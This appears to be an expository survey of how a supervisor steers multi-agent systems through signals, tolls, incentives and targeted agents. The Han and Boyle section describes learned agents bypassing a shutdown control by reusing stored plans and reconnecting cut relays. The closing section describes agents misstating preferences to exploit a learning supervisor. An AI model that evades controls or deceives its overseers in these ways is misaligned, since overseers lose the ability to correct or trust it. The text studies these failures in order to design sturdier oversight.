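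In one example, six agents each choose a communication channel with a bandwidth of 20, 50 or 100. Agents on the same channel share its bandwidth, and each agent has a price sensitivity between 0 and 1. The planner's signal is one of three price lists. Suppose each channel already has one other user. An agent with a sensitivity of 0.9 chooses the fastest channel when it costs 30 and the medium one costs 10, but switches to the medium one when the prices are 50 and 15. An agent with a sensitivity of 0.2 chooses the fastest channel under both lists. The planner therefore gains from sending them different signals. The table gives the planner's result as a share of what it achieves with a separate signal for every agent.

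| Planner's goal | One cluster | Two clusters | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue | 84.0% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Everyone on the medium channel | 88.2% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The planner starts with all agents in one cluster and repeatedly makes the split that helps most. Ten agents can be divided into three clusters in 9,330 ways, but after the first split, the planner has at most 255 further splits to compare.

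Even when a goal adds up over agents, a later split into clusters can help more than the previous one. Fiscko and colleagues conclude that it cannot, so the planner can stop once the gains are small, but their proof does not account for the planner changing a cluster's signal when its members change. Suppose one signal makes each of three agents cooperate 60% of the time, and each agent also has a personal signal that always makes it cooperate but never works on the others. The expected number of cooperating agents is then 1.8 with one cluster, 2.2 with two and 3 with three, so the second split adds twice as much as the first.

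A more serious limitation for learning agents is that the agents in this model have finished learning and react to signals with fixed policies. Suppose an app falsely tells 3,500 drivers on the Braess network that the shortcut is jammed, and at first they all stay away. As after a temporary closure, Q-learners that try the shortcut anyway will soon prefer it again, whatever the app displays. The advice used in steering avoids this problem because following it is in each agent's own interest.

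### Why cutting a channel may come too late

Learning can also undo an intervention on communication links. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) gives the example of a logistics system in which planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles and repair agents keep communications working. At first, every dispatch needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes while deliveries continue elsewhere.

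Then the agents get better at their jobs. Checkers keep verified routes as reusable plans, and repair agents learn to restore failed relays. Deliveries speed up and no agent breaks a rule. But the next time the supervisor withholds a region's routes to close it, vehicles keep entering because a checker passes a stored plan through a repaired relay to a dispatcher.

Han and Boyle distinguish between what creates a capability, what sustains it and what permits its effects. An intervention works only while the unwanted effect depends on what the intervention changes.

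| Intervention | What it acts on | Effect after the agents have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes | What created the ability to dispatch | The region stays open |
| Cutting a relay | Part of what sustains it | The region may close until a repair agent finds another path |
| A gate that accepts only dispatches with a current authorisation for the region | What permits the dispatch | The region closes, as long as every dispatch passes through the gate |
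| Shutting everything down | The whole system | The region closes, but so does every other one |

Similarly, if drivers in the Braess network first heard of the shortcut from an app, switching off the app will not bring them back to the old routes, because they have learned from their own trips that the shortcut is faster.

To state the supervisor's aim exactly, let $\mathcal{J}(h)$ be the interventions it may use after the system has gone through history $h$. Those that are good enough form the set

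$$\mathcal{F}_h = \{J \in \mathcal{J}(h) : \text{Risk}_h(J) \le \epsilon,\ \text{Service}_h(J) \ge u\}.$$

The risk is the worst-case probability of the unwanted effect over a fixed period, allowing for specified ways in which the agents might adapt. The service is the useful work that continues. For example, a supervisor might accept a 1% chance that a vehicle enters the closed region and require 90% of other deliveries to continue. Han and Boyle want this set of interventions never to become empty as the agents improve. Any single intervention can leave the set, provided that another is ready to replace it.

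The supervisor therefore has to test the gate and start using it before stored plans make withholding routes useless. Adding a gate is easy once somebody has noticed the bypass, but the bypass is hard to notice in advance because speed and compliance look the same with or without a gate. Han and Boyle suggest recording what each intervention assumes and which events should trigger a new check. For the gate, these events are any new relay and any delegation of dispatch authority.

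Repairs need similar care, because a repair agent may treat a relay that the supervisor has cut as a broken link and reconnect it. Han and Boyle propose letting repair agents suggest new connections, but requiring approval from a process the agents cannot modify. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it remains unknown how often real systems bypass their controls in this way.

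### Agents that punish rule-breakers

A supervisor that cannot change other people's agents may be able to add its own. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) applies this idea to social laws, which work only if agents obey them. An owner who knows that all the other agents obey can often profit by building one that disobeys.

In one example, agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and the law requires them to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors lose 5 each. If only one defects, it earns 10 and the other loses 10. Against an ordinary law-abiding agent, a defector therefore earns 8 more than it would by cooperating.

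The supervisor programs some of its agents to defect against known lawbreakers. A lawbreaker gets at most −5 from a punisher, which is 7 less than it would get by obeying. With $p$ punishers and $c$ ordinary law-abiding agents, an agent gains nothing by breaking the law if $7p > 8c$. If there are 100 law-abiding agents in total, at least 54 must be punishers. If the other owners know this and act rationally, nobody breaks the law, so the punishers never have to punish.

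The required share of punishers also depends on the law. If two cooperators earn 0 instead of 2, mutual cooperation has the same total payoff as one agent defecting while the other cooperates. A law that randomly assigns one agent to defect and the other to cooperate then leaves less to gain from cheating, because the assigned defector already gets its best payoff. The required share of punishers falls from over two thirds to over one third.

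### Agents that teach

Threats deter owners who know about them in advance, but a learning agent has to experience the consequences. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also studied a controlled teacher that repeatedly plays a game with a learning student and can influence the student only through its own choice of action.

Some actions are impossible to teach. If the action the teacher wants earns the student 3 or −2, depending on what the teacher does, and the other action earns 5 or 6, the student will learn the other action regardless. The hardest case in which teaching can still work is the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns the student more in the current round but the teacher can reward cooperation in later rounds.

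In the experiments, both players earned 10 for mutual cooperation and −6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 13 and its partner −13. One kind of student, a "blind" Q-learner, could not see what the teacher did or remember its own past actions. The other kind remembered the previous round and valued a reward in the next round at 0.9 of the same reward in the current round. The teacher played tit-for-tat, copying the student's previous action.

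A short calculation shows why memory matters. If the student has so far chosen at random, the teacher is equally likely to cooperate or defect now. By cooperating, the student earns −1.5 on average in this round. The teacher will then cooperate in the next round, which is worth 11.5 on average to a student that still chooses at random. The total is $-1.5 + 0.9 \times 11.5 = 8.85$. For defecting, the total is $3.5 - 0.9 \times 9.5 = -5.05$. A student that looks ahead should therefore learn to cooperate, while a blind one compares only −1.5 with 3.5 and should learn to defect.

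The results fit this. Students with memory cooperated almost 100% of the time if they experimented enough to discover the pattern. When they experimented little, a second Q-learner was a better teacher than tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat did poorly with blind students.

A teacher that knew blind students' estimates could still teach them. Such a teacher can try to cooperate just when the student is about to cooperate and defect just when it is about to defect, so that cooperation looks better than it is. Brafman and Tennenholtz computed a nearly optimal policy of this kind, and with it, blind students whose choices were fairly predictable almost always cooperated. The computation covered about 40,000 possible states of the student and took 12 hours on a 1990s workstation. A student that remembers just one round would have about $10^{18}$ states.

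A final experiment shows that a teacher may need to stop teaching at the right time. Two agents pushed a block for 10,000 rounds, and each preferred that the other push hard. When both were learning, they made 7,618 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000. A teacher that always pushes gently can get the student to push hard, but the pair then makes at most 10,000 hard pushes. The pair did much better when the teacher pushed gently at first and then switched to pushing hard. The student learned so slowly that it kept pushing hard, although pushing gently would now have earned it 6 instead of 3. Performance changed sharply around the best time to switch.

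### Guiding one agent to a better equilibrium

A supervisor may also get access to a single existing agent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two companies whose robots share a warehouse. Each company can program its robots to save space or to move fast:

| Payoffs to A, B | B saves space | B moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
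| A moves fast | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to save space, and another for both to move fast. If the supervisor gets A to save space, B earns 9 by doing the same and only 6 by moving fast, so B switches without the supervisor contacting it. A bonus of slightly more than 2 is enough to persuade A, and it can end once B has switched, as in steering.

The researchers analyse such cases with influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each decision, chance event and payoff. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and arrows into a payoff show what determines that payoff. From this diagram they derive a relevance graph, whose only nodes are the decisions. It has an arrow from B's decision to A's if A needs to know B's decision rule to choose well.

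In the warehouse example, the arrows run in both directions because each company's best rule depends on the other's. Agents that learn separately may therefore fail to coordinate. Guiding A breaks this cycle to the extent that the guidance settles what A does, because B can then learn its best reply to A. If A still reacts strongly to B, the problem remains.

The guidance comes from a pre-policy, a small neural network added to the targeted agent. It receives the agent's observations and a measure of how well the agent is meeting an extra goal, such as following a convention. Its output feeds into the part of the agent that estimates the value of actions. All agents earn the team's reward, and the targeted agent also earns a bonus for the extra goal. The extra goal must not conflict with the task, so that it selects only among equilibria that are equally good for the task.

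The researchers measure the effect of a pre-policy as the increase in the probability of reaching the desired combined reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, some pre-policy maximises this effect, and that some pre-policy does not reduce the probability. Doing nothing also satisfies the second claim, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

They tested the method in two environments, with five runs per setting. In the particle environment, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the target received a bonus for approaching a particular landmark. Over two million training steps, the guidance brought separately trained Q-learners to about the level of agents that trained jointly.

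The other environment was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The target learned a human convention of warning a teammate who holds a 5, which exists because the deck has only one 5 of each colour. It lost a point of reward whenever it gave a different hint while a teammate held a 5 that nobody had hinted at. Separately trained agents again did at least as well as jointly trained ones.

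The comparisons help show where the gains came from. A target given the bonus without a pre-policy still met its extra goal, but the team did worse at the task. When both players in a two-player team had a pre-policy, the team scored about as well as with one target but followed the convention less closely. In four-player games, guiding one player led to clearly higher scores than guiding all four.

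However, the guided teams had the largest advantage over agents that each trained a separate network. Ordinary agents that shared one network often did about as well as the guided teams. The guided teams also beat two methods that reward all agents for exploring or coordinating, but those methods were not given a human convention. The agents in all these experiments shared a team reward, so the results do not show that one guided agent can influence agents with conflicting interests.

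### When influence fails to spread

Guiding the most capable agent does not always help the team most. In a version of the particle environment with one agent five times as fast as the two normal ones, guiding a normal agent helped the team slightly more than guiding the fast one. The researchers attribute this to the two normal agents' difficulty coordinating with each other, which guiding the fast agent did not solve.

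Influence also depends on agents being able to interpret what they see. In Hanabi, the researchers added noise to the agents' beliefs about the cards. The guided team kept its advantage when the noise level was 0.2 in both training and testing, but lost it when noise of only 0.02 was added in testing alone.

Changing one agent's behavior can also fail to change the others' because of the payoffs. In the warehouse, each company gains more from saving space if the other does too, so getting one to save space gives the other a reason to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, getting one player to cooperate gives the other no such reason, since defecting still has the higher payoff. Targeting a single agent may also not be enough. If catching a stag takes three hunters and only one is committed to it, each of the other two should still hunt hare as long as the other does.

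On congested roads, guiding selected drivers off a route gives the others less reason to follow. Suppose all 4,000 drivers on the Braess network use the shortcut and the supervisor guides 1,000 of them back to the old routes, half to each. Each narrow link then carries 3,500 cars, so the shortcut takes 70 minutes and the old routes take 80. The other 3,000 drivers benefit, but the shortcut is now 10 minutes faster than the old routes instead of 5, so they have even less reason to leave it.

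### Whose preferences count in a network

The warehouse researchers picked their targets by hand and left the choice of good targets to future work. In a large network, the supervisor may not know who influences whom, and agents may lie about their preferences. *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) avoids choosing individual targets. Its planner sets one public price for each activity, such as a subsidy for a field of research, and decides how much weight to give each agent's preferences.

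With a single activity, agent $i$ chooses an effort $s_i$ and earns

$$u_i = p\,s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}w_i s_i^2 + \delta \sum_{j} G_{ij}\,w_i s_i s_j,$$

where $p$ is the price, $w_i$ is the agent's cost of effort, and $G_{ij}$ is positive if agent $j$ influences agent $i$. The last term means that effort pays more when the agents who influence $i$ also make an effort.

Suppose firm 1 learns from firm 2 but not the other way round, with $p = w_1 = w_2 = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $G_{12} = 1$. Firm 2 makes an effort of 1 and firm 1 an effort of 1.5. At equilibrium, an agent's payoff is proportional to its squared centrality (a measure of how much influence reaches it, directly or through others) divided by its cost. The planner therefore gives firm 1 2.25 times as much weight as firm 2 when setting the price. The agents with the most weight are those that receive influence rather than exert it.

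This holds only if everyone faces the same price. If the planner could pay the firms separately, a small increase for firm 2 would raise their combined payoff by 1.75 times the increase, compared with 1.5 times for firm 1, because firm 2's extra effort also helps firm 1. A supervisor should therefore look for influential agents if it can target individuals, but listen to influenced agents if it sets a common price.

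The planner can find the right price without a map of the network. In each round, it picks an agent at random and follows two short random walks from that agent through the agents who influence it. It then combines reports from the first agent and the two agents where the walks end, and adjusts the price slightly. Over many rounds, the sampling gives each agent the correct weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 317,080 researchers linked by joint papers, with simulated preferences over ten fields. The planner needed about 12,000 exchanges between pairs of agents to cut the welfare loss to a hundred-thousandth of its initial value. Other distributed methods needed at least 316 times as many. To cut the loss a hundred times further, the planner needed about 525,000 exchanges, and the best competing method needed only 10 times as many. Polling works less well when agents differ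 greatly or when the network depends on a few hubs.

A polled agent may misstate its preferences to move the price in its favour. Whether it should overstate or understate them depends on the rest of the network, which it cannot see. The planner keeps the agent uncertain by showing it several summaries of the random walks, only one of which is real. The planner chooses the false summaries so that overstating would hurt the agent if one of them were real, and understating would hurt it if another were. An agent that judges each option by its worst case then does best by reporting almost truthfully.

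Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 such cautious agents. The table shows the average error in the price, with the share of truthful reports in brackets:

| Influence between agents ($\delta$) | Differences in preferences | No decoys | Random decoys | Designed decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Small | 22.2% (0%) | 9.9% (59%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 0.05 | Small | 8.6% (0%) | 5.0% (59%) | 8.9% (100%) |
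| 0.05 | Large | 51.7% (0%) | 17.0% (50%) | 11.6% (100%) |

Designed decoys made every report truthful, but this did not always improve the price. Stronger influence between agents makes the random walks a noisier guide, and in the middle row the added noise outweighed the benefit of truthful reports.

The method also depends on the agents' attitude to uncertainty. An agent that hopes for the best case will overstate its preferences, and one that averages over the summaries may understate them. For agents that maximise their expected payoff, Zhang and colleagues use payments instead, which requires a planner that can collect money after each report. If the planner polls a learning agent often, the agent might compare its past reports with the price changes that followed and gradually learn which way to lie.

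## How the supervisor chooses type, targets and strength

The toll of 22.5 minutes on the Braess shortcut was calculated from formulas for every road's travel time, and the warehouse researchers chose by hand which robots to guide. In a larger system, a supervisor needs a method for deciding which agents to target, what kind of intervention to use and how strong to make it. It can't judge its options by the agents' current behaviour, because the agents will respond to whatever it chooses.

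### The two-level problem

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the intervention, such as a set of payments, and $x$ for the agents' actions. If the agents settle at the equilibrium $x^*(\theta)$, the supervisor's problem is

$$\max_\theta\ F(\theta, x^*(\theta)), \qquad F(\theta,x) = W(x) - C(\theta,x),$$

where $W$ is the value of the system's result and $C$ is the intervention cost. Mathematicians call this a two-level or bilevel problem, because the supervisor has to solve the agents' game to evaluate any $\theta$.

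Suppose a supervisor pays a single agent $\theta$ per unit of effort, and an effort of $x$ costs the agent $x^2/2$. The agent maximises $\theta x - x^2/2$, so it chooses $x = \theta$. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the supervisor, so after paying the agent, the supervisor earns $x - \theta x = \theta - \theta^2$. This is highest at $\theta = 0.5$.

The efficient effort, which maximises the value of the effort minus its cost to the agent, is 1. A payment of 1 per unit of effort would achieve it but leave the supervisor with nothing. At a rate of 0.5, the supervisor earns 0.25 and the agent 0.125, for a total of 0.375 out of a possible 0.5. The supervisor stops at half the efficient effort because raising the rate means paying more for every unit, including those the agent would have supplied anyway. If it treated the payment as a transfer and maximised the total, it would pay 1 per unit.

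### The gradient through the agents' response

With many parameters, the supervisor needs to know which way to change each of them. At an equilibrium inside the permitted range, no agent gains from a small change in its own action, so

$$g_i(x,\theta) = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff including any incentive. This condition must still hold after a small change in $\theta$. Differentiating it gives the agents' response, and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the supervisor's result:

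$$\frac{dx^*}{d\theta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

- $\partial F/\partial\theta$ is the direct effect on the supervisor's result if nobody changes their behaviour. For a payment it is usually negative.
- $\partial F/\partial x$ is what the supervisor gains when each agent does slightly more.
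- $\partial g/\partial\theta$ is how strongly the intervention pushes each agent directly.
- $-(\partial g/\partial x)^{-1}$ converts these pushes into changes in action, including the agents' reactions to one another.

*Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (2025) uses this calculation to adjust a recommender system. In the effort example, $g = \theta - x$, so the agent's response $dx^*/d\theta$ is 1. The direct effect of raising $\theta$ is $-x = -\theta$, so a supervisor that considered only this effect would cut the payment to zero. But each extra unit of effort is worth $1-\theta$ to the supervisor, so the full gradient is $1 - 2\theta$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.5$.

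The same calculation also helps the supervisor choose targets. If a second agent's effort earns more the harder agent 1 works, with payoff $\theta_2 x_2 - x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2/2$, it chooses $x_2 = \theta_2 + x_1/2$. Raising the payment to agent 1 by one unit then raises total effort by 1.5 units, while the same increase for agent 2 raises it by only 1.

| Scheme | Payment rate for agent 1 | Payment rate for agent 2 | Supervisor's net result |
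|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only agent 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Pay only agent 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.563 |
| Pay both the same rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Pay each its own rate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.667 |

Under the best scheme, agent 1 earns twice the rate of agent 2, although both make the same effort. If paying agent 2 also required monitoring that cost more than 0.104, the supervisor would do better to target agent 1 alone. The supervisor can't learn this from the gradient, because a fixed cost does not change with the size of the payment, so it has to compare the best result for each set of targets.

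The gradient also fails when behaviour does not change smoothly. Two hunters who both hunt hare ignore a bonus of 0.10 or even 1 for hunting stag alone. The gradient is zero, so the supervisor cannot tell from it that a bonus slightly above 3 would change their behaviour. The stag hunt also has two equilibria, so it is unclear which one $x^*(\theta)$ refers to.

In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the agents play a correlated equilibrium, as they might if the supervisor sent them recommendations. Among the approximate equilibria of this kind, they select the most random one, which is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs almost everywhere. One neural network, trained in advance, estimates this equilibrium, and a second learns to set the incentives by following gradients through the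 first. For each of three design tasks, a single incentive-setting network handled games with two to sixteen actions per player. But real agents may settle at a different equilibrium from the one the network estimates.

### What each method has to know

To calculate the exact gradient, a supervisor must know how the slope of every agent's payoff changes with every action. Other methods need different knowledge:

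| Method | What the supervisor needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the equilibrium | The agents' payoffs near the equilibrium | A model of how they learn |
| Black-box search | The agents' goals, well enough to simulate them | Derivatives |
| Gradient through learning steps | The agents' learning rules | An equilibrium |
| Reinforcement learning | Many trials, real or simulated | A formula for the agents' response |
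| Reward programs from a language model | The environment's code and the ability to retrain agents | A fixed form for the reward |
| Adjusting charges by social harm | The harm each action does, and a safe range of charges | The agents' private costs |

Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, use black-box search. Their supervisor picks some incentives, lets simulated agents learn until they reach an equilibrium, and records how well the system does. It then picks the next incentives by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which untested options are most promising. This keeps the number of tests low, which matters because each test is a complete training run.

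On a Braess network, the search found a toll on the middle road that spread traffic evenly. On a network with 8 junctions and 13 roads, modelled on part of London, it found three roads to toll within 150 tests. The supervisor's goal in these experiments was even traffic, which doesn't always give the shortest trips. On the network with 4,000 drivers, for example, traffic is even across the four outer roads only when the shortcut is empty, and trips are then slightly longer than they could be.

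Mguni and colleagues also used the method to spread 2,000 agents, such as freelance taxi drivers, across a region. They treated the crowd as a continuous density, which made such a large population manageable. Their proofs cover potential games, such as road congestion, in which a single function gives every agent's gain from changing its policy. Many other conflicts lack this structure.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a designer that uses gradients without waiting for the agents to reach equilibrium. The agents make a fixed number of learning updates, and the designer works out how different incentives would have changed those updates. The number of updates affects which incentive the designer chooses. Suppose the agent in the effort example moves a tenth of the way towards its best effort at each step. A supervisor that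 looks one step ahead counts only a tenth of the agent's eventual response and settles on a payment of 0.09 instead of 0.5. A supervisor that looks ten steps ahead counts 65% of the response and settles on 0.39.

A supervisor can also learn by trial and error, as Oesterle's does when it learns restrictions. In the AI Economist (2022), an influential early example, a planner learned to set taxes while simulated workers learned to respond. Thoma and colleagues point out that the AI Economist imitates human behaviour with heuristics and does not guarantee that the agents are at equilibrium. This is a weakness if the aim is to prove a theorem, but less of one if the real agents are not at equilibrium either. In both cases, the quality of the simulation limits the quality of the learned taxes.

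Language models can write the reward itself. Urgun and Gungor gave GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, the code of the two-cook kitchen described in the section on rewards. The model revised the reward program over two rounds, and the researchers trained cooks on each version. They also gave the model a diagnostic that checked whether a program rewarded useless actions.

The simulator's original bonuses included 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. All 407 soups delivered in the final tests by cooks trained on these bonuses were worthless, and most contained one onion instead of the required three. In the first round, penalising bad soups led to no valuable deliveries. Adding shared credit for useful ingredients raised the score to 110.7. Also crediting the supplier whenever a cook picked up a good soup raised it to 128.7 in the second round.

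With newly trained cooks, the final program averaged 87.2, compared with 65.6 for the hand-designed reward and 37.3 for a program the same model wrote without the diagnostic. There were only five training runs per reward, so the advantage over the hand-designed reward may be due to chance. As with the hand-designed bonuses, who received the credit had a much clearer effect. When all of it went to the cook at the pot, the score fell to 0.4. The cooks shared a task, so the experiment does not show whether a language model can write good incentives for agents with conflicting interests.

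Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, need neither a simulation nor the agents' payoffs. Their supervisor charges agent $i$ an amount $p_i$ per unit of its action and keeps adjusting the charge by

$$\dot p_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the social cost. The charge rises as long as more of the action would do harm and falls as long as more would do good. For example, a supervisor that wants an effort of 1 can count $(x-1)^2/2$ as the social cost. Its payment to the agent, which is a negative charge, then rises at the rate $1-x$ until it reaches 1.

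This rule adjusts charges in the right direction without the response matrix, provided that a change in charges always moves actions, on balance, the opposite way. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the rule reaches the social optimum if the game has a unique equilibrium for every set of charges, the agents learn faster than the supervisor adjusts the charges, and the supervisor starts within a known safe range. In the effort example, the rule arrives at a payment of 1 rather than 0.5 because it ignores what payments cost the supervisor.

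### An algorithm that counts the cost of payments

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for a supervisor that does count this cost. Each agent plans its own route through a changing environment, and the supervisor can add a payment for each action in each state. The agents do not affect one another, but the supervisor's result depends on what they all do.

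Let $\pi_i$ be agent $i$'s policy, $\theta_i$ the payments it can earn, $V_i(\pi_i;\theta_i)$ its expected total reward and $V_i^*(\theta_i)$ the highest reward it could get. The supervisor maximises

$$f(\theta,\pi) = V_{\text{supervisor}}(\pi) - w\,C(\theta)$$

subject to

$$q(\theta,\pi) = \sum_i \big(V_i(\pi_i;\theta_i) - V_i^*(\theta_i)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the cost of the payments. The constraint function $q$ can never be positive, and it is zero only if every agent is doing as well as it can. The supervisor can therefore search over payments and policies together, as long as it ends with policies the agents would choose for themselves.

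At each step, the algorithm moves payments and policies in the direction $\nabla f + \lambda\nabla q$, with

$$\lambda = \max\left(\eta - \frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla q\rangle}{\|\nabla q\|^2},\ 0\right).$$

Moving along $\nabla f$ improves the supervisor's result, and moving along $\nabla q$ brings the plan closer to what the agents would choose. The weight $\lambda$ is just large enough for $q$ to improve at a minimum rate set by the constant $\eta > 0$. The method doesn't require second derivatives. For a particular payment, $\nabla q$ depends on how often the planned policy would earn it, minus how often the agent's own best policy would. The algorithm tends to raise payments where the plan calls for more visits than the agent would make on its own.

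Wei and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point, where no small change improves the supervisor's result without making the plan less acceptable to the agents. With step size $\xi$ and $K$ steps, the smallest remaining violation of these conditions is of order

$$\sqrt{\xi} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\xi K}}.$$

The first term does not shrink with more steps. Greater accuracy requires a smaller $\xi$, which in turn requires more steps.

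A stationary point may be far from the best solution. In one example, the supervisor earns 5 if one of two agents changes its goal and 6 if both do. Agent 1 will change for a payment of 1, and agent 2 for a payment of 2. The supervisor nets 4 by paying only agent 1, 3 by paying only agent 2, 3 by paying both and 0 by paying neither. All four options are stationary points. Paying neither is one because a small payment costs money but doesn't change either agent's goal.

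The experiment had the same problem. Two robots on a six-by-six grid each preferred a goal worth 10 to goals worth 8, and the supervisor wanted them to visit the less valuable ones. All runs started with payments of 2:

| Starting policies | Final payments | Supervisor's net result |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's best reply to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The policies the supervisor would like most | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
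| One robot likely to comply, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The obvious starting point, the agents' current behaviour, gave the worst result. A supervisor should at least try several starting points, including the behaviour it wants. The algorithm also assumes that agents who are indifferent between options choose the one that best suits the supervisor. The theorem assumes that agents are independent, so it does not cover congestion or other conflicts between them.

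### Unknown preferences

A supervisor that does not know what the agents want has to learn it from their responses while it is already paying them. Suppose an agent responds to a payment of 0.5 per unit of effort with an effort of 0.5. It may have no interest in the work and a cost of $x^2/2$, or it may value each unit of work at 0.5 and have a cost of $x^2$. The supervisor cannot distinguish these cases as long as it keeps paying 0.5, but to get an effort of 1 it would have to pay 1 per unit in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

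Ratliff and Fiez had already combined estimation with incentives. Their planner estimates the agents' costs and looks for incentives that make the desired outcome a stable equilibrium under its current estimate. Agents who follow their own gradients should then return to that outcome after small disturbances.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, published a method in October 2026 that deliberately varies the payments. It covers agents who share an environment that changes linearly with their actions and whose costs are quadratic. The planner knows how the environment works but not the agents' costs. Each round, or season, has the following steps:

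1. The planner calculates the taxes and subsidies that would produce the social optimum if its current estimates were right, and that would add up to zero.
2. It adds a small random amount to each of them. In season $h$, the size of these random amounts is proportional to $h^{-\gamma}$, so they gradually shrink.
3. The agents see the incentives and play the equilibrium.
4. The planner observes their actions with some error and updates its estimates by a form of least squares that corrects for the bias this error causes.

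If the random amounts shrink too fast, the planner learns too little from them, and if they shrink too slowly, they keep distorting the agents' behaviour. With $n$ variables describing the environment, the theorem's best compromise is $\gamma = 1/(4n+2)$. After $H$ seasons, the average excess in social cost is then of order $H^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the average net payment is of order $H^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring very slowly growing factors. With two variables, reducing the first bound by a factor of ten takes 100,000 times as many seasons, and reducing the second by the same factor takes ten billion times as many.

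In a simulation, three countries polluted two shared bodies of water and a planner subsidised clean-up. Average excess cost and net payments approached zero. A planner that used its estimates without adding random amounts stopped improving at a much larger error. However, the simulation used $\gamma = 0.03$, so the random amounts were still 81% of their original size after 1,000 seasons (83 years if a season is a month).

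The steering methods that learn payoffs let agents learn more slowly, whereas the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues requires agents to play the new equilibrium in every season. However, their method works in a shared environment with continuous actions and doesn't need recommendations.

### Choosing the type of intervention

When a supervisor can model the system, it can solve the two-level problem separately for each type of intervention and compare the best results. On the Braess network, the average trip takes 64.69 minutes with the best toll and 65 with a barrier. For 4,000 drivers, the toll saves a total of 1,250 minutes each morning. If the supervisor returns the revenue, the toll is the better choice as long as its extra running cost over the barrier is less than the value of the time saved.

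Other decisions come up while the agents are working. It is tempting to intervene wherever failure looks most likely, but an agent that is bound to fail anyway gains nothing from help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the value of intervention $i$ after history $h$ as

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

where $Q$ is the expected result after subtracting all costs. The supervisor should choose the intervention with the highest value, or let the agent continue if none is positive.

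Suppose a completed task adds 100 points, advice subtracts 2 and an override subtracts 20. Agent A succeeds 10% of the time, with or without advice, and 25% with an override. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time alone, 75% with advice and 85% with an override.

| Agent | Chance of failure if left alone | Value of advice | Value of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −2 | −5 |
| B | 40% | 13 | 5 |

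The supervisor should leave A alone and advise B, although A is more than twice as likely to fail. More accurate failure probabilities would not help, because the ones in the table are already exact.

In simulated household tasks, an oversight program made better choices when it was trained to predict the value of intervening rather than the chance of failure. Its average shortfall from the best choice fell by about 70%. On 300 new tasks, training on the outcomes of interventions reduced calls to a stronger model from 48% to 35% of cases and raised the success rate from 37% to 45%, though gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

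Ordinary records contain only the outcome of the action the supervisor took. To get the missing outcomes, Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed each run to the same point and tried every option from there. With learning agents, a supervisor would also have to restore what each agent had learned by that point and run the simulation long enough to see how the intervention affected later learning. In a three-day test, a barrier that works on the first morning may look better than a toll that takes longer to work.

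The value of targeting one agent in a population also depends on which others the supervisor targets. In a stag hunt that requires three hunters, committing one hunter to the stag achieves nothing, but committing two gives the third a reason to join them. A supervisor that evaluated each hunter separately would conclude that none was worth targeting.

### Agents that exploit a learning supervisor

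All the learning methods above treat behaviour as evidence of what agents want or how they respond. An agent that knows this can change its behaviour to get better terms.

In the effort example, an agent that secretly values each unit of its own effort at 0.4 chooses $x = \theta + 0.4$. A supervisor that knew this would pay 0.3. The agent would then make an effort of 0.7 and earn 0.245, and the supervisor would earn 0.49. If the agent instead always acts as if it had no interest in the work, the supervisor concludes that it has to pay 0.5, and the agent responds with an effort of 0.5. The agent then earns 0.325 in every round, even though it never stops pretending, while the supervisor's earnings fall to 0.25.

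Vasileiou and colleagues' rule is even easier to exploit. It keeps raising the payment while effort is below 1, so an agent that holds its effort at 0.9 can push the payment to the limit of the permitted range. Their theorem excludes such an agent by assuming that agents approach the equilibrium for whatever charges are in force, and Helou's condition on regret excludes it too.

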